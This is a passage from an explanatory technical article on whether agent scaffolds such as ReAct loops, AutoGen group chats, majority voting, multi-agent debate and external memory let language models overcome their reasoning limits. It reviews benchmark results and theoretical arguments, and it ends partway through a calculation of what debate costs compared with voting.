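# Whether agent scaffolds overcome the reasoning limits of language models

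## What agent scaffolds are and what it means to overcome a reasoning limit

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent scaffold is the software that developers write around a model so it can carry out a task. The scaffold controls what text the model sees, which tools it can use, how often it runs and how its outputs are used. A coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests and tries again after a failure is a language model inside a scaffold. A group of chatbots that exchange messages about a problem and return one answer also runs inside a scaffold.

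A model inside a scaffold often scores higher on a test than the same model called once, and researchers disagree about what the gain means. A scaffold usually uses more computation, and a system with ten attempts should beat a system with one. It may also supply information the model never had, such as facts from a search engine or error messages from a compiler. Its designer may have written hints about the task into it. Or the scaffold's structure might let the model work out things it could not work out alone, which is what people usually mean by overcoming a reasoning limit. All four explanations can hold for the same system, and a higher score alone is not enough to tell which ones do.

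### The underlying model and the single pass

The underlying model is the language model inside the scaffold. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the full system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the "harness" (their word for the scaffold), E is an environment such as a website or a code repository, and U is the user or institution that sets the objective. At a minimum, the scaffold fixes the opening instructions, the available actions, the format of results, the rule for what stays in the model's limited input, and the rule for stopping. A benchmark score measures the whole system, because changing the available commands or how feedback reaches the model can change the outcome even when the model's weights stay the same.

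The usual baseline is a single pass, meaning one call to the model with no repeated sampling and no exchange of messages. A single pass can still be long, as in chain-of-thought prompting, where the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer. For example, if a lot has three cars and two more arrive, the model writes that there were three cars, that two more arrived, and that 3 + 2 = 5 before answering 5. Every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the written steps work as scratch paper.

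Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write long chains of this kind without being prompted to. A single pass from a reasoning model may already contain a plan, a check and a second attempt, which the scaffolds of 2022 and 2023 had to supply from outside. The original results below come from models without that training, so they are a poor guide to how much the same scaffold would add now.

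### A ReAct loop

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between writing thoughts and taking actions, each of which returned an observation. For factual questions, they allowed three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if no such page exists. "Lookup" returns the next sentence containing a given phrase on the page. "Finish" submits an answer.

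One of their questions asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends (an orogeny is an episode of mountain building). It takes two facts, which area and how high, and the loop gets them like this:

1. The thought lays out a plan: search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The action searches for "Colorado orogeny", and the sentences that come back do not mention an eastern sector.
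2. The thought notes the gap, and the action looks up "eastern sector". The returned sentence places it in the High Plains.
3. The action searches for "High Plains". Wikipedia has two regions of that name.
4. The thought settles on the one in the United States. A new search gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The action finishes with that range.

In ReAct, the scaffold only reads the action off the model's text, runs it, appends the result to the transcript and calls the model again with the longer transcript. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that at step t has a context c_t, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, and picks an action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an element of L. It extends the context to c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), which affects what the model does next, but it doesn't change the outside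 world or return an observation.

People wrote the Colorado trace by hand. Yao and colleagues put six such traces into the prompt as worked examples, and the model had to follow the same format on new questions.

They tested PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two or more Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, where the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

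| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than chain-of-thought and slightly worse than a direct answer, even though only ReAct could search Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts to find out why. Invented facts accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. These errors included loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.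 Access to Wikipedia fixed the problem of missing knowledge, but ReAct's rigid format seems to have made the reasoning worse.

ReAct did much better on tasks that consist of acting. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of games and the average prompt in 57%. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of chore reached 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, against 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans. The prompts without thoughts used the same example traces with the thoughts deleted, so the comparison isolates the written reasoning fairly well. The benefit also depended on the model. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting came last of the four methods on HotpotQA, and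 it came first only after further training on 3,000 successful traces.

### A multi-agent chat

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for building systems of agents that send one another messages. An agent can be a model with its own instructions, a person, or a program that runs code. In each round of a group chat, a manager calls a model to pick the next speaker, collects that speaker's message, and sends it to everyone else.

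One test task was to calculate how much a person would earn by buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the last 30 days and selling them at the highest, and to save the result to a file. The chat had a user proxy (a stand-in for the human), an engineer, a critic and a code executor. Designers often add a planner, in which case a run might go as follows. The planner splits the job into fetching prices, finding the low and the high, and writing the file. The manager calls on the engineer, which writes a script. The critic objects that the high may have come before the low, which would make the trade impossible. The engineer revises the script, the executor runs it, and the whole group receives the output or the error message. The manager continues until a message signals the end. The planner, engineer and critic can all be the same underlying model with different instructions, and only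 the executor, and a human if one is present, can bring in information from outside the model.

On twelve hand-made tasks with GPT-4, the group chat solved eleven and a simpler two-agent system solved nine. When Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt the manager used to pick speakers, the group chat solved eight. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Their larger result is on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, where AutoGen scored 69.48% and plain GPT-4 scored 55.18%. AutoGen used two agents, one that wrote Python and one that ran it. Plain GPT-4 could not run code, so the 14-point gap combines the effect of conversation with the effect of running code. A ReAct agent with Python and a three-role debate system did worse than plain GPT-4 on a sample of 120 hard problems, and Wu and colleagues left both out of the full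 test.

They also give an unusually clear example of a scaffold adding its designers' knowledge. Their two-agent system for ALFWorld succeeded in 54% of games. They read its failed attempts, identified the common sense the model kept missing, and wrote a few sentences to supply it, such as the rule that one has to take an object before examining it. Adding a third agent to provide these sentences raised the success rate to 69%.

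### Majority voting

A much simpler scaffold uses no tools, roles or messages. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled many chains of thought from one model for the same question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer. With 40 samples, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

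The arithmetic behind this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Take five independent answers to a question with two possible answers, each right with probability 0.7. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

Adding voters pushes the probability that the majority is right towards 1 if each answer is right more than half the time. If each answer is right less than half the time, adding voters lowers it. For example, when each answer is right with probability 0.4, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

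Voting helps this much only if the answers are independent. If the five answers always agree, voting changes nothing and accuracy stays at 70%. Samples from a single model fall between these two cases, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70%, but a vote of five now scores about 99% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, or about 75% overall. Adding more votes would barely raise that figure.

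Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, since the right answer only has to be the most common one. It can be the most common even if it appears in well under 50% of the samples, as long as the wrong answers vary enough. But voting cannot produce an answer that no sample contains. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 0.0% on one of the puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, both with and without voting.

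### A debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which several copies of a model first answer a question separately. In the next round, each copy receives the others' answers and reasoning and is told to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer. Three copies and two rounds require six calls to the model. The copies usually converge on one answer without a judge.

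One of their examples puts a positive whole number on each face of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner labels add up to 1001, and the question is what the faces add up to. The sum of the corners equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. In round one the three agents answered 18, 1001 and 31, so a vote would have tied. In round two all three answered 31.

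With GPT-3.5 on 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On 100 problems from GSM8K, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The reported margins of error on GSM8K are around four points, so debate's lead over voting there could be noise. The lead on arithmetic is too large to be noise, but debate made six calls and the vote only three, and researchers now compare the two using equal compute. Debate also beat a single agent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 71.1% to 63.9%. Du and colleagues ran no vote on their factual tasks because, they said, the responses are hard to compare. That is a fair reason for the short biographies, but multiple-choice answers are easy to compare.

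Du and colleagues reported that agents sometimes converged on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it. The agents also agreed with each other rather easily, and prompts that made them slower to agree led to longer debates and better final answers.

Debate as a way for a weaker judge, such as a human, to supervise a stronger model is a different use of the word.

Voting is a good control for debate because a debate without communication is several separate answers and a vote. *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) describes a multi-agent framework by its agents, its orchestration (who runs when), its communication structure and its shared environment. In a debate, the agents run in a fixed order and each one receives every answer. An AutoGen group chat is harder to match with a control because the manager chooses the order during the run and the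 agents may have different tools.

### Three limits that a scaffold might overcome

Claims about overcoming a reasoning limit can refer to at least three different limits, and people regularly treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

The lowest limit is the single-pass limit, which is the score a model gets with one call per problem. Researchers call this score pass@1. They test whether a scaffold exceeds it by running the scaffold and a single call to the same model on the same problems. In 2022, majority voting exceeded it by 18 points on GSM8K. Exceeding this limit is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether roles or discussion help unless the simpler method had the same budget of tokens, calls or money.

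The sampling limit is what the model gets right in at least one of many independent samples. If a single sample is right with probability p, then at least one of k samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the average of this probability over a set of problems is called pass@k. A problem that the model solves one time in fifty will usually seem unsolvable from a single sample, yet 256 samples contain a correct solution more than 99% of the time. A vote among the samples would still usually miss it, because some wrong answer will be more common. The system lacks a way to recognise the right answer among its outputs, which a compiler or a proof checker may be able to provide.

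Work on training has produced a similar dispute. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems stayed within the reasoning limits of the models they started from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@256 as a proxy for that limit and describes a method that raises both pass@1 and pass@256. The method finds problems near or beyond the limit, gives the model guidance on them from an outside teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. Copies of one model that talk only to each other have no such teacher, so it is unclear where they would get a new solution.

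Showing that a scaffold passes the sampling limit requires problems that the model misses in hundreds of samples but the scaffold solves on a comparable budget, without the answer key. Du and colleagues report debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. These cases are suggestive, but three wrong answers are too few to show that the model would keep missing the problem. A model that is right 30% of the time will start about a third of three-agent debates with three wrong answers (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

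Pass@k means little where guessing works, since 256 random picks on a four-option question will almost surely include the right one. A tool can also get a system past the sampling limit without improving its reasoning. If a model does not know the elevation of the High Plains, one Wikipedia search will help more than any number of samples because it supplies the missing fact.

The novelty limit concerns problems unlike anything in the model's training data. Evidence that a scaffold overcomes it has to come from held-out tasks, which the scaffold's designer did not see during development and which were not used in automatic tuning or in training the model. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so researchers alter known questions or invent new ones. Some use unfamiliar games, where scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

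### Pattern matching and abstraction

Arguments about the novelty limit are often about whether a model "really" reasons or "merely" matches patterns. This can be tested without settling what happens inside the model if both terms are defined by how the model behaves when a problem changes. Pattern matching means reaching an answer because the problem resembles familiar examples, so the model succeeds less often when surface features change but the underlying problem does not. Abstraction means finding a rule that covers the given cases and still works on new cases that look different.

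One test, then, is to reword the prompts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) did this with ReAct's prompts for ALFWorld and found performance sensitive to changes as small as synonyms in the worked examples. It concludes that ReAct succeeded because those examples closely resembled the task, not because of the interleaved thoughts. The original set-up is consistent with this explanation, since Yao and colleagues supplied separate worked examples for each type of chore.

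Another test is to give the model longer problems than the examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues included a puzzle in which the model joins up the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". PaLM-540B was already perfect on two-letter items, which matched the length of the examples. With four letters it scored 65.8%, and a vote over 40 samples raised that to 70.8%. Voting is good at removing random slips, so if slips had caused the 34-point drop, the vote should have recovered most of it, but it recovered only about five points. Most of the failures must have been common to many samples. This is consistent with the model having learned the rule only for the short case, though it may also have known the general rule and lost its place in the longer input.

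The same tests work on a scaffold if the model is also tested in a single pass without it. Suppose a model scores 60% alone and 80% with a scaffold on a familiar set of problems, and we then change the surface details of every problem. If both scores fall to 40%, the scaffold's gain depended on the familiar details. If the model scores 40% alone and 60% with the scaffold, the scaffold still adds 20 points but hasn't reduced the model's sensitivity to surface changes. To credit the scaffold with better abstraction, we would want the scaffolded system to lose clearly less than the 20 points that the model loses alone.

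## What theory says messages, memory and tools can add

When copies of one model debate a question, everything they write comes from the question, the model's weights and chance. Scaffolds like this therefore add no information about the answer that a single copy given the question lacks. That is a theorem, but it is only weak evidence that such scaffolds won't improve scores, because a model can have all the information it needs and still fail to work out the answer.

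### Messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base the objection on the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent would have (including its own earlier reasoning), and M the messages that agents pass to one another. The agents compute the messages from the context, perhaps with some randomness, so M = g(C). The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is then

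I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Suppose a case file concerns four equally likely suspects, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the culprit. One clue in the file shows that the culprit is left-handed, which rules out two suspects. Another shows that the culprit lives in London, which also rules out two, and only one suspect fits both clues. The file carries 2 bits about the culprit. A summary that mentions only the first clue carries 1 bit, and someone who reads only that summary will name the right suspect half the time. A summary with both clues carries the full 2 bits, and no summary of the file can carry more.

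A short argument extends the inequality from bits to error rates. Any method that picks an answer from the messages M can be matched by someone who has the context C. They can generate messages the same way the agents did and apply the method to those, which gives the same answers with the same probabilities and therefore the same error rate. The lowest error rate that any method could reach using C is therefore no higher than the lowest using M, which Tran and Kiela write as P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

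The proof compares ideal readers, but real models don't make perfect use of their context. They overlook facts in the middle of long inputs, and irrelevant text distracts them. Tran and Kiela represent this by giving the single agent a degraded context C̃, in which some of the relevant material is missing or hard to recover. The messages M still can't carry more information than C, but the inequality doesn't determine whether M or C̃ carries more, because the agents computed M from C, not C̃.

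The order can flip if the case file is long, say 500 pages. Suppose a single reader finds each of the two clues with probability 0.6 and guesses among the suspects who remain. This reader is right 64% of the time (0.36 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.25). If two agents instead read half the file each, with one clue in each half, they have less to read and might each find their clue with probability 0.9. A third agent that receives their findings is then right about 90% of the time. Their messages contain far less information than the file, but on average they include more of the clues than the single reader finds.

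The theory predicts that a single agent should do at least as well as a multi-agent system when the context is short and clean, and that its lead should shrink as the context gets longer or noisier. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, which gave both the same number of reasoning tokens, the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent systems at every budget except the smallest.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a related result for a setting where every agent receives a shared context and agent i also receives private evidence X_i. If the private evidence, taken together, adds no information about Y beyond the shared context, then exchanging messages adds none either, however many rounds the agents take. Copies of a model that debate the same prompt meet this condition because they have no private evidence.

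Both proofs apply only to a closed system. If an agent searches Wikipedia, the page it retrieves is not a function of C, and the context plus the page can contain more information about the answer than the context alone.

### An answer can be fixed and still take work

The question "What is 4,738 × 6,291?" completely determines its answer, so I(Y; C) is already as high as it can be and an ideal reader would make no errors. Most people still can't do the multiplication in their heads, so they write down four partial products (4,738, 426,420, 947,600 and 28,428,000) and add them to get 29,806,758. The partial products add no information about the answer to what the question already contains. They help because each one is easy to compute from the lines before it, while the answer is hard to compute in one step.

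The data processing inequality allows messages between agents to raise accuracy, because the minimum in P_e is taken over all possible methods, including ones that no actual model can carry out. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing more tokens lets it do more. Chain-of-thought raises accuracy on many tasks, even though a chain of thought, like a message between agents, is a function of the question and some randomness. If the inequality ruled out gains from messages, it would rule out these gains too.

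If identical agents with the same prompt and no tools beat a single agent, the theorem rules out the explanation that they told each other facts missing from the prompt. They may have done more computation, divided it up better, or caught mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states explicitly that the theorem does not imply that either debate or voting is better when both use the same number of tokens.

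Tools also differ in whether they supply information or only do computation. A search engine can supply information. A calculator or a Python interpreter supplies none in the technical sense, since its output follows from its input, but it computes that output far more reliably than a model does on its own.

### What several agents can compute

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) analyse the size of any computational benefit from extra agents and the resources it requires. They use an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks only at the highest-scoring position, and they split an input of length N equally among w agents. At each time step, an agent writes a token of its own reasoning, sends a token to another agent or to all of them, or receives one.

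They measure three quantities. Size is the total number of steps that all agents take. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the previous one, so it represents elapsed time. The communication budget is the number of steps at which an agent sends a message.

Two results hold for every task. First, a single agent can imitate any group by taking each member's turn in sequence, and the total work stays the same up to a constant factor. So in this framework a group can finish sooner than one agent, but not with substantially less total work. Second, a group can finish sooner only if the number of messages it needs grows with the length of the input or the number of agents. If that number is fixed, one agent can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps.

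This leaves three possible situations, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a natural task for each of them. Up to constant factors, the costs are:

| Task | Total steps | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value stored under a given key | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking: follow a sequence of updates | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Multi-hop questions with k hops | w × k | k | k |

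In recall, each agent searches its own part of the input, and the one that finds the key reports the value. Extra agents don't save time, but they let the system handle an input too long for a single agent, with almost no coordination.

State tracking is the task that a group of agents can finish faster than one agent. The simplest case is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. As with multiplication, the input fully determines the answer, yet a single transformer of this kind needs a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the string's length. Suppose four agents each take two digits of the string 11100100. They find even, odd, odd and even. The first two agents combine their results into odd, as do the last two. Odd and odd make even, which is correct because the string has four 1s. With 1,024 digits and 32 agents, the depth falls from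 about 1,024 steps to about 37, made up of 32 steps for each agent's share and 5 rounds of combining results, and the agents send roughly 32 messages. The total work is still about 1,024 steps, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no group can do it in substantially less.

Adding agents may not speed up multi-hop questions. To find the boss of George's friend, an agent must first learn who the friend is, and one agent may hold that fact while another holds the fact about the boss. The group has to broadcast the question, wait for a name, broadcast the next question, and so on for k hops. In the worst case, the agents send on the order of k messages and finish no sooner than a single agent would, apart from a possible logarithmic factor that the proof leaves open. Many questions that people give to research agents have this form.

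Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that communication sometimes needs far fewer agents than voting. If each voter reads the whole string but can write a chain of only about log N steps, getting parity right by majority vote takes a number of voters that grows exponentially in some power of N. Agents that pass partial results to one another need only N members and the same depth. This comparison holds elapsed time equal, but most equal-budget experiments in this field count tokens, which are closer to a measure of total work. One agent with a chain of about N steps also solves parity, for about the same total work as the communicating group.

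These theorems describe what transformers with suitable weights could do, but a trained model may not have such weights, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran the protocols with Llama models. On parity, the protocol that combines partial results was the most accurate, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. On multi-hop questions, the protocol that should do best in theory usually beat a majority vote but sometimes lost to it on the shortest chains. On those chains, the risk of an error in one of the rounds seems to have outweighed the protocol's benefit.

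The researchers devised the parallel algorithm and wrote these protocols into the scaffold by hand, so the model only had to count a few digits or combine two results. Agents that have to invent their own division of labour face a harder problem, which the theorems don't cover.

### What an external memory adds

A model that reads inputs of bounded length and always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton. It can receive only finitely many inputs, so in theory a huge lookup table could replace it. Some simple tasks are impossible for any finite automaton, such as checking whether the brackets in a text balance when they can be nested to any depth.

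An external memory removes this restriction. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves this for Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, by having it simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads 0, a rule might have it write 0, move right and switch to state B. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program if that program is on the tape. Schuurmans chose a very small one, with 15 states and two symbols.

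In Schuurmans's scaffold, the memory holds the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each state. The scaffold fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol under the head and calls the model. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The scaffold extracts these with simple text matching, updates the memory and repeats until the next instruction is "halt". Schuurmans kept the scaffold's processing weak so that the universality would not come from it.

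The machine has 15 states and two symbols, which would give 30 different prompts, but one state ignores the symbol, so there are 29. Schuurmans ran all 29 with randomness switched off, and the model gave the correct reply each time. Since no other prompt can occur, this amounts to a proof that the system simulates the machine perfectly for as long as it runs. A fixed model with enough memory can, in principle, compute anything that any computer can.

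The universality theorem requires unlimited memory and puts no limit on the number of model calls, which can be enormous even for simple tasks. A more serious limitation for the question of reasoning is that Schuurmans wrote the program, and the model carried it out one line at a time. An agent with a hard problem has to come up with the algorithm itself, and universality has no bearing on whether it can.

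The other gap is reliability, because Schuurmans could check every prompt in advance, whereas an agent in ordinary use keeps meeting new ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.999 and never corrects itself, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Schuurmans reports that even his tiny set of prompts took effort to get right. Several other models failed, and he could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". Models have improved a great deal since then, though the proof did not depend on how good the model was.

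In a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) criticised the earlier result for leaving part of the work to text-matching code outside the model. They replaced the separate memory with a text that serves as a queue. The model's window slides along the text while the model adds its output to the end, which it later reads. With one system prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal queue-based system.

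They then proved that a 4-gram model, which is just a table of which symbol follows each run of three symbols, can also simulate any Turing machine when it generates text this way. Universality is therefore easy to achieve once a system can reread and extend its own output, and it isn't evidence of strong reasoning. The useful lesson for scaffolds is the narrower one that, without some growing store of text, there are tasks that a model of any quality must fail once the input is long enough.

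### What a debate does to the agents' beliefs

Neither theorem about computation describes what happens when agents read each other's answers and revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a simple model of this. Each agent has a positive number for each possible answer, which can be pictured as the number of balls of one colour in an urn. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as parameters, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Overall, the probability of giving an answer equals its colour's share of the urn. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it saw, including its own.

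Suppose the urn holds S balls, of which a share p have the colour of the right answer, and the agent sees n answers from agents like itself. On average np of these are right. The expected new share is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p(S + n) / (S + n) = p.

Belief in the right answer rises in some debates and falls in others, but its expected value doesn't change, which makes it a martingale.

For example, suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that p = 0.6. If four of them answer correctly in the first round, every agent's share of balls for the right answer rises to 7/10. If only two do, it falls to 5/10. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6.

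A vote can still do better than a single agent, but debating first does not improve it. A majority of these five agents is right about 68% of the time without discussion and about 67% of the time after one round of debate. The debate does not change each agent's expected belief, but it makes all their beliefs depend on the same chance first-round answers, which makes a vote less useful.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds when all agents are identical and every agent reads every agent. It also holds for a single agent that keeps rereading its own answers, so the theorem covers a simple kind of self-correction. The condition can fail if the agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours, because their beliefs then drift apart.

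The model also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a flawless proof adds one ball to the urn, and so does a bare assertion. A supporter of debate should object to this assumption, because the case for debate is that correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones. The theorem leaves open that debate can help, but shows that it needs something that favours the truth, which exchanging answers does not provide.

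Choi and colleagues accept this, and they tested a version in which an agent that reaches the right answer never changes it. Accuracy rose well above that of a vote, but applying the rule requires the answer key. In ordinary debates, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat on most tests, as expected of a martingale. On formal logic, however, agents running Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, with most of the fall in the first two updates. With 126 questions, this could be partly noise, but it looks more like a steady drift towards a lower level than directionless change.

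### The conformity threshold

A model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi allows for such a drift. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right before the round, the expected share afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

so the change is

p′ − p = (1 − p)a − pb = a − (a + b)p.

The change is zero when p equals

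p* = a / (a + b).

On average, the group gets worse above this threshold and improves below it. In every round, the distance from p* shrinks to 1 − a − b times its previous value.

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, then p* = 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.667. A group that starts with a 0.75 share of right agents gains 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 from wrong agents that correct themselves and loses 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 from right agents that give in, so its share falls to 0.725. A group that starts at 0.50 gains 0.10 and loses 0.05, so it rises to 0.55. Over the next two rounds, the first group falls to 0.708 and then 0.695, while the second rises to 0.585 and then 0.610, as both approach p*.

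In this example, wrong agents are twice as likely to switch as right ones, but the stronger group still loses accuracy because it has three times as many right agents as wrong ones. A round helps only if a/b exceeds p/(1 − p). At 50% accuracy, wrong agents need only be more likely to switch than right ones, but at 90% they must be more than nine times as likely. Other things equal, debate therefore becomes harder to justify as the underlying model gets better at the task, although a better model might also be better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

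The assumption of constant rates is crude. An agent that disagrees with four others is presumably more likely to give in than one that disagrees with a single agent, so a and b should depend on how many peers are right. In the urn model, the pull of the majority adjusts so that there is no drift at any level of accuracy, whereas constant rates produce a drift unless the group is already at p*.

Researchers can estimate a and b from the transcripts of real debates, but changed answers alone don't prove persuasion. If agents ignored each other and answered afresh in every round, with a 70% chance of being right, then a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and p* = 0.7. A researcher would see many changed answers and a group exactly at its threshold, even though no agent had influenced another. Measuring persuasion therefore requires a control group in which the agents answer again without reading their peers' messages.

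### Three conditions under which communication can help

If identical agents with the same evidence gain no information from each other, and their discussion does not inherently tend towards the truth, communication can help only if the setup differs in some way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three possible sources of benefit, without presenting them as established effects: the agents hold different evidence, an external checker tests their answers, or their models make different errors.

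When evidence is split among agents, a message can give its reader new information, but the agents may need to share all the evidence before any of it helps. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Knowing two bits still leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, so an agent needs all three. The agents therefore have to share what they know and use what they receive correctly. In a test with split clues, they seldom disclosed everything they held. If all the evidence fits into one context that a model can read well, it is often easier to give it to a single agent. That agent needs no messages, and by the data processing inequality, messages derived from the same evidence again could not add information about the answer.

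An external checker supplies the asymmetry that debate lacks. Suppose it accepts a change to a right answer with probability 1 − f and a change to a wrong answer with probability g. The two rates become a(1 − f) and bg, and a round of discussion improves the group if

g < (a/b) × ((1 − p)/p) × (1 − f).

If the group that started at 0.75 and fell is given a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of good changes, it will improve as long as the checker lets through less than 2 × 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.6 of the bad changes. If the checker lets through only 10% of them, the threshold p* moves from 0.667 to 0.18/0.19 ≈ 0.95, and the group rises to 0.79 after one round. But a single agent that draws many samples can use the same checker to choose among them, so a fair comparison gives the checker to both systems. Otherwise the gain from the checker will look like a gain from discussion.

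The third condition concerns correlation. If K agents make errors with an average correlation ρ, their pooled answers are about as reliable as those of

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Five agents with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and five with ρ = 0.2 are worth 2.8. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and models from different developers may do so less often. Using different models can also lower the average accuracy, if the additional ones are weaker, and this may cancel the benefit. Moreover, a vote among different models already benefits from the lower correlation without a single message. A debate among them has to beat that vote before communication deserves any of the credit.

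## Debate and group chat against voting at equal cost

A debate among five copies of a model starts with five separate answers, which could be voted on without any debate. Comparing the debate's result with a single answer from the model therefore combines the benefit of extra answers with any gain or loss from the agents reading one another's answers.

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of extra answers from that of discussion by scoring the vote before the discussion began. They ran Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judging which chatbot replies people prefer. Across the 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate 71.5% and a vote of five 74.7%. Debate beat a single run by 4.5 points only because of the extra answers, which added almost 8 points before the discussion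 lost about 3 of them.

Nearly all of that loss came from mathematics. Qwen scored 76% on arithmetic with debate and 99% with voting, and both models also scored lower with debate on GSM8K. Over the other ten pairs, debate and voting had nearly the same average score, as the martingale argument predicts. Longer debates did worse, and the average fell to 69.1% after five rounds. When a central agent collected the answers and wrote each update, both models scored below their single runs.

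### Sizing a fair comparison

These results count strongly against debate because the vote used fewer tokens. A debate generates the same first five answers and then adds a discussion. If debate had won, the result would have been harder to interpret, since the tokens used for discussion could have gone toward more samples for the vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes this a rule. A vote that scores at least as well with no more tokens is enough to show that communication gains nothing over voting, but showing that communication helps requires comparing it with a vote that had at least as many tokens available.

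Counting calls understates what a debate costs, because the agents also read one another's answers. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and one independent sample uses c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer. The agents make KT calls. In every round after the first, each of them also reads the latest answers of the K − 1 others. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that the same tokens would buy:

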